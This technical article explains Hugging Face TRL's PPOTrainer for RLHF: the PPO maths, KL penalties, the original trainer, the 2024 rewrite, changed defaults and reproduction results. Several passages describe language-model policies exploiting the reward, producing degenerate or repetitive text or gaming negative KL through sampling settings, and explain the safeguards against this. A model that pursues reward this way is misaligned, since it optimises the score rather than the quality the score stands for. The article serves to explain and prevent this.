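# PPOTrainer in Hugging Face TRL: reinforcement learning from human feedback, the 2024 rewrite and its later status

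## How RLHF with PPO works, and the first TRL trainer

TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning) is Hugging Face's open-source Python library for training language models after pretraining. Its PPOTrainer class carries out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward learned from human comparisons. The class is named after Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the model. Two different programs have had this name. The original trainer has its roots in 2020, and Hugging Face removed it in version 0.12.0. The PPOTrainer in later versions is a 2024 rewrite, first released as PPOv2Trainer. Both run PPO, but users work with them in very different ways.

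### The three stages and the four models

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, divide RLHF into three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a pretrained model to imitate example answers that people wrote. The result is the SFT model. The developers then sample several responses to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model on the choices. The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer, which gives a whole response a single score $r(x,y)$. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, its training loss is

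$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises above the rejected one's.

In the PPO stage, the language model generates responses to prompts, and the reward model scores them in place of people. PPO then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. An episode consists of one prompt, one sampled response and its score.

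Four models take part in this last stage. The policy is the language model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting policy, used to measure how far the policy has drifted. The reward model scores each finished response. The value model predicts, at each token (a word or piece of a word), how much reward is still to come. One network can fill more than one of these roles. Huang and colleagues say the method usually requires three or four models in GPU memory, which they count among its main drawbacks.

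### From a score to token-level advantages

A policy that pursues the reward model's score and nothing else can end up with text that scores well and reads badly. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* mentions responses full of exclamation marks or emojis and, in the worst cases, strings with no relation to natural language. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

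$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, and $\beta$ a coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty. Implementations spread the penalty over the tokens. Each token $y_t$ receives a reward of

$$R_t = -\beta\,\big(\log \pi(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big)$$

and the last token receives the reward model's score on top.

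PPO also needs to know which tokens deserve credit for the score. It uses the advantage, which is how much better a token turned out than the value model expected. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) computes it from the last token backwards:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

$V_t$ is the value model's prediction at token $t$, and both $V$ and $A$ are treated as zero after the last token. $\delta_t$ is the reward just received plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. The discount factor $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models, so a late reward counts as much as an early one. $\lambda$ controls how much the $\delta$ values of later steps count toward a token's advantage. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is just $\delta_t$, which relies heavily on the value model's accuracy. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 counts all later steps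 in full, which removes that bias but makes the estimate much noisier. $\lambda$ is usually set to 0.95.

The worked example below uses the text "usually, he would" from Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a blog post about reproducing OpenAI's early RLHF code. The post treats the last three tokens as the response. The log-probabilities and the final score of 0.4 also come from the post, but the value predictions are invented for illustration. The example uses $\beta = 0.05$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$.

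| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, policy | −3.6528 | −5.0406 | −3.2339 |
| Log-probability, reference model | −3.3213 | −4.9980 | −3.8690 |
| Difference | −0.3315 | −0.0426 | 0.6351 |
| Token reward | 0.0166 | 0.0021 | 0.3682 |
| Value prediction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Advantage | 0.275 | 0.167 | 0.068 |

The third token is now more likely than under the reference model, so its penalty is 0.05 × 0.6351 ≈ 0.0318, which leaves 0.3682 of the score. The other two tokens are less likely than before and get a small bonus. (The blog post omits the penalty's minus sign, which would reward drift; TRL's code includes it.) The last advantage is 0.3682 − 0.3 ≈ 0.068. For the middle token, the surprise is 0.0021 + 0.3 − 0.2 ≈ 0.102, and adding 0.95 × 0.068 from the next token gives an advantage of 0.167. Repeating this step gives 0.275 for the first token. Its advantage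 is the largest because the response kept turning out better than predicted, and most of each later surprise is added to it.

### The clipped losses

With the advantages in hand, an obvious next move is to raise the probability of every token in proportion to its advantage. Sampling is expensive, though, so PPO makes several updates on the same batch of responses, and after the first update the data no longer come from the current policy. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI dealt with this in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Their objective uses the probability ratio $\rho_t$, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability at the time of sampling:

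$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage contributes no gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage contributes none once its ratio falls below 0.8. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when a token has moved the wrong way. If a token with a positive advantage has dropped to a ratio of 0.7, the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient still raises the token's probability. The clip approximates a trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the older algorithm TRPO enforced such a limit with second-order methods, which need far more computation than clipping.

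The KL penalty and the clip are easy to confuse. The penalty compares the policy with the frozen reference model throughout the run, whereas the clip compares it with a version from a few updates earlier, which is replaced with each new batch.

The value model learns at the same time. Its target for each token is the return $G_t = A_t + V_t^{\text{old}}$, and its loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big((V_t - G_t)^2,\ (V_t^{\text{clip}} - G_t)^2\big)\Big]$$

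where $V_t^{\text{clip}}$ is the new prediction, held within 0.2 of the old one. In the example, the first token's old prediction is 0.1 and its target 0.375. Suppose an update has lifted the prediction to 0.35. The clipped version stays at 0.3, its error is the larger of the two, and it does not depend on the network's weights any more, so the token gives no further push until the next batch.

### A film-review experiment

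Leandro von Werra, a machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, created TRL, according to O'Reilly's *Leandro von Werra*. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning* describes the experiment that introduced the library. GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, received the opening words of an IMDB film review and had to finish the review in a positive tone. The reward came from a BERT model trained to recognise sentiment in IMDB reviews, not from human feedback. Each step generated and scored 256 reviews, and the run took about two hours on one P6000 GPU.

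Von Werra, Belkada and colleagues (2020), in *TRL*, credit the structure of the PPO code to Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI and their paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). A comment in the trainer's source also refers to OpenAI's later code for learning to summarise. Early releases of TRL did little besides PPO. Hugging Face's *TRL* page for version 0.2.1 describes a library that uses PPO to optimise GPT-2, BLOOM, GPT-Neo and similar models.

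The film-review set-up shaped the interface of the original PPOTrainer, which had no built-in component for a reward model. The user wrote a training loop that took a batch of prompts, called generate() to get responses, scored them by any method that gave one number per response, and passed the prompts, responses and scores to step(). Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page suggests string length, the translation metric BLEU or a model of human preferences as possible rewards.

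The policy model also produced the value estimates. The user wrapped the language model in a class that added a value head, a dropout layer followed by one linear layer, which computed one number per token from the policy's last hidden state. This adds almost no memory, but because the policy and the value head share the rest of the network, the value loss also changes the weights that produce text. The trainer multiplied the value loss by 0.1 to limit this interference. By default the head began with random weights, whereas OpenAI's 2019 code set them to zero. A new run in TRL therefore began with arbitrary value predictions, which made the early advantages noisy.

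### Inside step()

The source file, Hugging Face's *ppo trainer*, shows what happened on each call:

1. The method checked that prompts, responses and scores matched the batch size. It could also rescale the scores by their running standard deviation or clip them, though both options were off by default.
2. It ran the policy and the reference model over every prompt with its response and stored the log-probability of each response token, together with the value head's predictions.
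3. It built the token rewards, with the KL penalty on every token and the score added to the last one.
4. It computed advantages and returns with GAE, then whitened the advantages, which means that it shifted them to mean zero and scaled them to unit variance.
5. It shuffled the batch, split it into mini-batches, recomputed log-probabilities and values with the current weights, and took a gradient step on the combined policy and value loss. By default it went through the batch four times.
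6. It logged statistics and adjusted $\beta$.

Whitening rescales the advantages and also subtracts their mean, so the sign of a token's advantage depends on how it compares with the rest of the batch. If the three-token response above were the entire batch, the mean advantage would be 0.170, and the third token's advantage of 0.068 would become negative. PPO would then make that token less likely, even though it did better than the value head predicted.

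Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same token gets a different probability on each pass. Huang and colleagues warn that this makes the KL penalty unreliable and pushes the ratios away from 1 before the policy has changed. The original trainer avoided the problem by putting the model into evaluation mode before every forward pass, including those used for training.

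These were the main defaults in version 0.11.0, shortly before the removal:

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| learning_rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | Size of each weight update |
| batch_size | 128 | Episodes per call to step() |
| mini_batch_size | 128 | Episodes per mini-batch |
| ppo_epochs | 4 | Passes over each batch |
| gamma, lam | 1, 0.95 | GAE |
| cliprange, cliprange_value | 0.2, 0.2 | Clipping of the ratio and of the value |
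| vf_coef | 0.1 | Weight of the value loss |
| init_kl_coef | 0.2 | Initial $\beta$ |
| target, horizon | 6, 10,000 | Adaptive KL controller |
| early_stopping, target_kl | off, 1.0 | Halt on a large policy change |
| ratio_threshold | 10 | Skip broken mini-batches |

The default batch settings had changed. In version 0.7.8, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page still listed a batch size of 256 and a mini-batch size of 1. With these settings, each call to step() made 256 × 4 = 1,024 weight updates, each from a single episode. With the later defaults, each call made four updates, each from 128 episodes, so two people who both reported using "TRL's PPO with default settings" could have run quite different optimisations.

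### The adaptive KL controller

Choosing $\beta$ is awkward. In the human evaluations of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results and the best values lay around 0.01 to 0.02. Ziegler and colleagues had run into another difficulty: runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes drifted from the reference model by quite different amounts, which made them hard to compare. Their answer was to fix the amount of drift and let $\beta$ vary. TRL adopted the idea and switched it on by default. After each call to step(), the controller computed

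$$e = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\text{target}} - 1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\left(1 + e\,\frac{n}{\text{horizon}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes in the batch. If the policy has drifted further than the target, $\beta$ rises, and if it has stayed closer, $\beta$ falls. At the start of a run the policy and the reference model are identical, the KL is zero, and the controller begins by loosening the penalty.

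The controller adjusts $\beta$ slowly. With 128 episodes per batch and a horizon of 10,000, $\beta$ can change by at most 0.256% per step, so halving it takes about 270 steps, or some 35,000 episodes. Over a run of 10,000 episodes, a $\beta$ that starts at 0.2 stays between roughly 0.16 and 0.24. The initial coefficient therefore matters a lot in short runs, despite the adaptation. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used TRL's PPO with adaptive control, searched initial values from 0.2 to 0.4, and discarded any run that ended with a KL above 20, because high KL had coincided with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

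The KL per token that the target implies also depends on response length, because TRL summed the KL over all tokens of a response and averaged the sums over the batch. A target of 6 works out to 0.25 per token for the 24-token responses in OpenAI's 2019 experiments, but 0.025 for responses of 240 tokens. OpenAI's code had the same target and horizon, so TRL's defaults came from a setting with very short texts.

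Users could choose among four ways to measure the divergence at each token. The default, "kl", was the difference of log-probabilities. The "abs" option took the absolute value of that difference, and "mse" took half its square. The "full" option summed over the entire vocabulary, which gives the exact divergence at that position but requires the complete output distributions of both models. For the three-token example, "kl" adds up to 0.261, "abs" to 1.009 and "mse" to 0.258. The "kl" estimate is correct on average when the tokens are sampled from the policy, but it can be negative for individual tokens, as it is for two of the three here.

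### Negative KL and the safeguards

A negative KL turns the penalty into a bonus, which a policy can learn to exploit if the tokens do not come from the distribution that step() assumes. The FAQ names two generation settings that cause this. Top-k sampling picks only among the $k$ most likely tokens, so the policy can flatten its distribution until each of those tokens has a lower probability than under the reference model, and they will still be picked. A minimum length blocks the end-of-sequence (EOS) token until the response is long enough. Until then, the policy can raise the EOS token's probability without ending the response, which makes every sampled token less likely than under the reference model. (The FAQ says that the policy lowers the EOS token's probability, but that would raise the KL.) The same problem had already appeared in the film-review experiment, where PPO exploited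 the generation heuristics of Hugging Face's transformers library.

Hugging Face advised turning off top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and the minimum length, and keeping the KL between 0 and 10. If the average KL fell below −1, the trainer printed a warning but continued training. Sampling temperature could cause a similar problem. OpenAI's code divided the model's raw outputs by the temperature before computing log-probabilities, and in an informal test for the 2023 blog post, the KL rose too fast without that step. TRL's step() did not do this division, so its log-probabilities matched the sampler's only at a temperature of 1.

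Two further safeguards appeared after the earliest releases. If the average probability ratio in a mini-batch exceeded 10, the trainer set both losses to zero. Early stopping, off by default, ended the passes over a batch once the policy had moved too far from its state at sampling. The threshold was 1.5 times target_kl, measured as the average fall in log-probability per token. At the default target_kl of 1.0, the typical token had to become about 4.5 times less likely before training on the batch stopped. The check came after the weight update, so the update that exceeded the threshold was not undone. Both safeguards could catch a run that was already breaking down, but they did little to keep a healthy run stable.

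### What the user gained, and what the user had to do

The open loop made experiments easy to set up. A reward could come from a classifier, a rule, a person at a keyboard or a combination of these, and changing it took a few lines of the user's own script. An optional mask let the user exclude chosen response tokens from the losses. Memory needs were also modest. Many users trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, with methods such as LoRA. The trainer switched the adapter off to obtain the reference model, so one network served as policy, value model and reference model. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting* used this setup because of a limited computing budget. Some of the trainer's code survives in verl, a separate reinforcement learning library whose developers mark their GAE function as adapted from TRL's trainer file.

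In return, the user was responsible for everything outside step(), including the SFT model, any reward model, the sampling settings, the length of the run and the handling of unfinished responses. Because step() added the score to the last token it received, whether or not that was an EOS token, a response cut off mid-sentence was treated like any other unless the user's scoring function penalized it.

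The official example in version 0.7.8 could mislead users because it took the number of passes over the whole dataset from ppo_epochs, which sets the number of passes over each batch. Anyone who copied it got four passes over each batch and four over the dataset. By version 0.11.0, Hugging Face had set the number of dataset passes separately, to ten.

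## The 2024 rewrite, step by step

The rewrite began as an attempt to reproduce an earlier result. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and reported that the summaries improved with model size. Huang and colleagues reproduced this pattern in March 2024 with Pythia, a family of open language models, and listed 25 implementation details they had to get right. They chose summarisation because summaries are short, which makes runs faster, and because their faults are easy to spot.

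Shengyi Huang, the paper's first author, then brought the method into TRL with a pull request titled "PPO / Reinforce Trainers", which is listed in a changelog republished by Safety CLI, a software-security service. The developers name the paper as the basis for the new class in *PPOv2 Trainer*, an early Hugging Face documentation page. Many of the class's default settings come directly from the summarisation task.

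### From prompt to score

In the reproduction, a batch holds 512 prompts. Each contains a post's forum name, title and text, and ends with "TL;DR:", Reddit's cue for a summary. If a prompt exceeds 512 tokens, the code drops its last paragraph, so the text does not stop mid-sentence. The code pads shorter prompts so that every row of the batch has the same length.

The padding goes on the left because a language model continues from the end of its input, and padding on the right would come between the post and the summary. The reward model was trained on right-padded text, but left padding hardly changes its scores as long as an attention mask hides the padding. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues measured an average difference of about 0.0005.

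The policy then samples up to 53 tokens for each prompt. OpenAI had limited its reference summaries to 48 tokens, and the same texts are at most 53 tokens long with Pythia's tokenizer. TRL uses 53 as the default for every task, so a user who trains a chat assistant and doesn't change `response_length` will train on answers that stop after about forty words.

The default temperature of 0.7 also comes from the paper. It favours likely tokens. If the policy gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, the second is sampled only about 4% of the time. As in OpenAI's 2019 code, the log-probabilities used in training have to be computed at the same temperature.

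In the paper's procedure, the policy keeps sampling after an EOS token until it has filled all 53 positions, and the code then replaces everything after the first EOS token with padding. In TRL, the stop_token setting controls this truncation. It is off by default, but Hugging Face's benchmark commands turn it on.

The padding token has to differ from the EOS token. Many scripts use one token for both, including Hugging Face's example for the original trainer. The loss in supervised fine-tuning ignores padding, so if the EOS token counts as padding, the model never learns to produce it. Huang and colleagues warn that such models often keep writing without stopping. In the original trainer, Hugging Face's generate() method cut each response just after its first EOS token, so sharing the token did not affect that step.

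Using the same token for padding and end of sequence (EOS) would also make the scoring wrong. The paper's code finds the end of a response by locating the first padding token and stepping back one position. If EOS is also the padding token, the first one the code finds is the EOS that ends the response, so it reads the score one token too early.

The position matters because the reward model's training loss applies only to its output at the EOS token. The network also outputs a number at every other token, but training doesn't make those numbers meaningful. In one summary that Huang and colleagues show, ending "leave me alone?", the output is 0.65 at the EOS token, 0.24 at the question mark, −1.83 at "alone" and −4.63 at "leave". In all the responses they examined, the outputs before the EOS token were almost always negative.

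### The EOS trick

Some responses reach the 53-token limit without an EOS token, so the reward model's scores for them aren't valid. Huang and colleagues replace these scores with a fixed −1, which they call the EOS trick. This also encourages the policy to end its responses within the limit. OpenAI's released summarisation model always finished within 48 tokens, and Huang and colleagues suspect that a similar rule was responsible, since OpenAI's 2019 code had one.

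The first version of PPOv2 worked the same way. A flag called non_eos_penalty switched the trick on, and penalty_reward_value set the replacement score. The release notes for version 0.11.0, as copied by the release-tracking site NewReleases, include a change by Rylan Schaeffer that made non_eos_penalty consistent across several trainers. In current versions, the setting is called missing_eos_penalty and takes a positive number. The trainer subtracts this number from the reward model's score instead of replacing the score.

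The printed summary shows how much the two rules differ. The reward model processes text from left to right, so its output at a given token is the same as if the response had ended there.

| Where the response ends | Reward model's output | Score replaced by −1 | Penalty of 1 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the EOS token | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| After the question mark | 0.24 | −1 | −0.76 |
| After "alone" | −1.83 | −1 | −2.83 |
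| After "leave" | −4.63 | −1 | −5.63 |

A fixed score for unfinished responses works poorly when finished responses score even lower. In another of the paper's examples, the largest reward model gives the SFT model's finished summary −3.42 and the human-written one −1.66. An unfinished response would get −1, which is higher than both. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by shifting the reward model's scores so that the human summaries average zero, but individual summaries can still score well below −1.

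Subtraction avoids that abrupt change in score, but it relies on outputs that the reward model's training never made meaningful. In the table, stopping after "leave" scores 2.8 points lower than stopping two words later, a difference that has little to do with quality. The rule works here because outputs before the EOS token tend to be low anyway. With a reward model that lacks this tendency, a penalty of 1 could be too weak, since the scores of the paper's reward models had standard deviations of about 1.4 to 1.9.

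Hugging Face recommends the trick but leaves missing_eos_penalty unset by default, so unfinished responses keep their raw scores unless the user sets it. The trainer logs the number of EOS tokens as val/num_eos_tokens, which users can check to see whether the policy is learning to finish its responses.

### From score to update

The trainer next computes a KL penalty for each response token, with a fixed coefficient of 0.05, and adds the score at the end of the response. Later versions let the user choose how to estimate the KL. With $u_t = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)/\pi(y_t)$, the two options are

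$$k_1 = -\log u_t, \qquad k_3 = (u_t - 1) - \log u_t$$

$k_1$ is the difference of log-probabilities that the original trainer used, and it is still the default. $k_3$ adds a term that averages zero over tokens sampled from the policy, so both estimators are correct on average, but $k_3$ varies less and is never negative. For the three tokens of "usually, he would", $k_1$ gives −0.332, −0.043 and 0.635, while $k_3$ gives 0.062, 0.001 and 0.165.

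Hugging Face's description of the setting quotes the view that $k_3$ "appears to be a strictly better estimator". That holds for measuring the divergence, but here the estimate also enters the reward. The first of the three tokens is less likely under the policy than under the reference model, so $k_1$ gives it a bonus, which pulls its probability back up, while $k_3$ gives it a penalty, which pushes its probability further down. $k_3$ does remove the bonus that policies could exploit when the KL turned negative, but $k_1$ is the sounder choice for limiting drift from the reference model.

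Computing the advantages also requires value predictions, which now come from a separate model. Huang and colleagues follow OpenAI in initializing it as a copy of the reward model, because a network that can already score summaries gives the policy better gradients early in training.

Even so, the copied model predicts poorly at first. It inherits the negative outputs seen above, so it might predict −5 midway through a summary that later scores 0.65. During training it learns to predict the final result from each token, and Huang and colleagues compare the trained value model to a reward model that works token by token.

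Until then, many tokens look better than predicted because the predictions are too low. Without a correction, PPO would make nearly all of these tokens more likely, whether good or bad. Advantage whitening subtracts the batch mean, which removes the shared error. It also prevents a batch with unusually spread-out advantages from producing an outsized gradient.

Whitening the rewards is optional and off by default. It happens before the advantages are computed, and the code adds the mean back after rescaling:

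$$\tilde R_t = \frac{R_t - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 10^{-8}}} + \mu$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the token rewards. If the mean were not added back, every token's reward would shift by the same amount. Because rewards are summed over a response, a positive mean would then lower the total more for longer responses, which would push the policy toward shorter ones.

Adding the mean back does not fully prevent such a shift, because the formula rescales the distances from the mean but not the mean itself. If the three tokens in the example were the whole batch, whitening would turn their rewards of 0.0166, 0.0021 and 0.3682 into about −0.53, −0.62 and 1.54. The total stays the same, but two tokens that had almost no reward now have clearly negative ones. The effect is much weaker for longer responses with larger scores, though the setting can still change how much the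 policy gains from an extra token.

The trainer then makes four passes over the batch with the clipped losses. By default it does not divide the batch into mini-batches, so each pass ends in one weight update. A run of one million episodes in batches of 512 makes about 7,800 updates. The reproduction had 116,722 prompts, so each one was used eight or nine times, with a new response each time.

Huang and colleagues turn dropout off in all three stages of RLHF so that every probability ratio is 1 on the first pass. If dropout raised a token's log-probability by 0.2, the ratio would be 1.22, which is above the upper clipping limit. A token with a positive advantage would then contribute no gradient, even before any weight had changed. The trainer logs the mean ratio as val/ratio, and Hugging Face advises users to investigate if it is far from 1, such as 2 or 0.1.

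The batch size is the number of responses per GPU, times the number of GPUs, times the number of gradient accumulation steps (the small batches whose gradients the trainer adds up before an update). Hugging Face's benchmark command sets 16 responses per GPU and four accumulation steps, which gives a batch of 512 on eight GPUs. With the default settings on a single GPU, the batch has eight responses, so the updates and whitening statistics are far noisier than in the runs that the other defaults came from.

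### The two trainers compared

| | Original PPOTrainer (0.11.0) | Rewrite (current version) |
|---|---|---|
| Training loop | The user writes it and calls step() | train() runs it |
| Source of scores | Any function that returns one number | A reward model |
| Value estimates | Value head on the policy | Separate value model |
| KL coefficient | Adaptive, starting at 0.2 | Fixed at 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, constant unless the user adds a schedule | 3 × 10⁻⁶, falling linearly |
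| Batch size | 128 per GPU | 8 per GPU, times accumulation steps |
| Response length and temperature | Set in the user's script | 53 tokens, 0.7 |
| Unfinished responses | Left to the user's scoring function | Optional missing_eos_penalty |

The settings for GAE, clipping, passes per batch and the value-loss coefficient (0.1) are the same in both. The coefficient no longer serves its original purpose, because the value model shares no parameters with the policy.

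Huang and colleagues used the lower learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO so that others could repeat their work without searching for a rate. OpenAI had searched for one separately at each stage.

The biggest loss for users was that they could no longer take scores from any source. In the forum thread *What's the correct way to do thumbs up/down style training?*, a user describes a model that learns while it runs. Each time someone rates a response, the script passes the prompt, the response and the rating to step(). The rewrite doesn't support such a script, because it samples the responses itself and requires a reward model that can score them immediately. It also no longer directly supports rewards based on a rule or on text length.

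The rewrite also removed several safeguards, namely the adaptive KL controller, early stopping, score clipping and the threshold for extreme ratios. Because the KL coefficient is fixed, how far the policy drifts from the reference model depends on the size of the reward model's scores, so users have to monitor the logged KL themselves. Training also needs more memory, because the small value head has been replaced by a value model, which roughly doubles the number of weights in training if it is the size of the policy. For their largest model, Huang and colleagues had to move the reference model and the reward model to CPU memory.

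In exchange, users got a complete training program that handles sampling, truncation, scoring, checkpoints, evaluation and learning-rate schedules, and logs sample responses during the run. It can split models across GPUs with DeepSpeed, a library for distributed training. By default, it gathers the policy's weights on each GPU to speed up sampling. If the policy is too large for one GPU, the user can turn this off, which slows generation. The rewrite removes many opportunities for error for someone with a reward model and a set of prompts, but it is much less useful to a researcher who wants to experiment with the training loop.

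### Three releases and a reused name

Hugging Face replaced the old trainer over three releases. The first, v0.9.3, introduced PPOv2, which the developers called experimental and "more aligned with OpenAI's PPO implementation" in an announcement reproduced in NewReleases' *v0.9.3 RLOO / PPOv2 Trainer, RM Visualization*. The release also added a trainer for RLOO, a lighter alternative to PPO that Hugging Face presented on 12 June 2024 in *Putting RL back in RLHF*. The developers deprecated the original trainer in 0.11.0 to give TRL's trainers a consistent API, and removed it in 0.12.0, which came out before the end of 2024.

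| Release | PPOTrainer | PPOv2Trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.8.6 | Original trainer | Not yet available |
| 0.9.3 | Original trainer | Rewrite, experimental |
| 0.11.0 | Original trainer, deprecated | Rewrite |
| 0.12.0 | Rewrite | Deprecated name for the rewrite |

Version 0.11.0 also fixed a problem in the new class. Users could pass the same model object as both policy and reference model. The two would then change together, and the KL penalty would always be zero. After another change by Schaeffer, the trainer stops with an error if they do this.

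Reusing the name caused more confusion than removing the class would have. Tutorials for the original trainer refer to a class that still exists, but almost everything around it has changed. Old scripts often fail first at the configuration, because PPOConfig no longer accepts model_name. The trainer's config argument is now args, and tokenizer became processing_class in 0.12.0, according to the release notes copied by NewReleases. The constructor also requires a reward model, a value model and a training dataset. Even after a user fixes all this, the script fails at step(), which the new class does not have. In current releases, the import fails first because the class has moved to trl.experimental.

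TRL still includes the old trainer's value-head wrapper, which makes some of these errors hard to interpret. In a course forum thread about training the language model FLAN-T5 to write less toxic summaries, a learner reports that the wrapped model lacks the attribute base_model_prefix. Someone replied that the script passes no value_model to PPOTrainer. Only the rewrite takes that argument, so the learner had probably run old-style code with a newer version of TRL.

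To run such a script, users have to either rewrite it around train() or install an older release. The user in another forum thread, *PPO Training does not improve SFT model outputs*, chose an older release and marked the script as compatible with TRL 0.11.3. Anyone trying to repeat a published TRL experiment also needs the version number, because the name "PPOTrainer" alone does not identify which implementation ran.

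## What the reproduction runs measured

Most of the evidence behind the rewrite comes from code outside TRL. In 2023 Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 RLHF program and compared the two versions' learning curves. The Pythia summarisation runs of 2024 used another codebase. Hugging Face tested TRL's trainer with a single benchmark run on the smallest Pythia model from those runs.

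### The 2023 reproduction and the Adam optimiser

OpenAI's 2019 code trained GPT-2 to continue book passages in a positive or descriptive style. On both tasks, the learning curves in Hugging Face's 2023 blog post are nearly identical to those of OpenAI's code. To make the comparison, the researchers needed a machine with eight 32 GB V100 GPUs, the only kind on which OpenAI's code ran, and had to replace training data that had been partly lost.

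They also had to change the optimiser. OpenAI had used TensorFlow, the reproduction used PyTorch, and the two frameworks implement Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, slightly differently. Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v_t$, of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. A small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the divisor away from zero. With $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$, the weight changes are

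$$\Delta\theta_{\text{PyTorch}} = -\alpha\,\hat m_t\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}, \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{TensorFlow}} = -\alpha\,\hat m_t\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $t$ is the update number, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change. In PyTorch's version, $\epsilon$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$. With the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999, this factor is 0.03 at the first update, 0.31 at the hundredth and 0.80 at the thousandth, so the same $\epsilon$ shrinks PyTorch's early updates far less.

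Suppose $\epsilon$ is $10^{-5}$ and a weight's first gradient is also $10^{-5}$. PyTorch moves the weight by half the learning rate, and TensorFlow moves it by 3% of the learning rate. With a gradient of 0.01, both move it by nearly the full learning rate. The difference therefore mainly affects weights with small gradients.

To measure the effect, the researchers recorded prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's code and trained on them with different versions of Adam. These were the results after two epochs:

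| | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the initial policy | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Mean ratio | 1.005 | 1.011 | 1.004 |
| Variance of the ratio | 0.0008 | 0.0054 | 0.0008 |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

PyTorch's Adam moved the policy about six times as far in KL as TensorFlow's, and changing the position of $\epsilon$ removed almost all of the difference. In full training runs with the small GPT-2, the choice of Adam version hardly affected performance. With the larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version produced spikes in KL and score, and in one sentiment run the KL reached 17.5, against a target of 6. A likely reason is that larger models spread a gradient of the same total size over more weights, so each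 weight's gradient is smaller. The researchers also suspected a link to the negative KL values that RLHF users had reported, but they did not test it.

The researchers did not try to reproduce the summarisation task because they had found the training slow and brittle. The run they describe took almost four days on a machine costing $31 an hour, or close to $3,000 in total, and used only about 30% of the GPUs' capacity. The reward went up, but the model overfitted and did not become the "smart copier" that Ziegler and colleagues had reported, a model that picks out useful sentences from the source text. Judging by the hardware and the name of the log project, this run used OpenAI's own code, so it is weak evidence about the reproduction. It does suggest that matching curves on two style tasks with 24-token responses did not guarantee success on harder tasks.

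### Summarisation at three model sizes

In the 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the summarisation task. They ran the SFT, reward-modelling and PPO stages with four random seeds at each size. Each PPO run lasted one million episodes, and the learning rate was the same at every size.

The reward models improved with size:

| Reward model's agreement with | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
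|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices, Reddit summaries | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Human choices, news summaries | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5's choices | just under 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The human comparisons were a demanding test because they came from 241 different pairings of summary sources, compared with 47 in the training data. The accuracy on news is encouraging because the reward models had trained only on Reddit posts. But accuracy varied widely between batches of human labels. The 1B model scored 50.8% on one batch and 77.1% on another.

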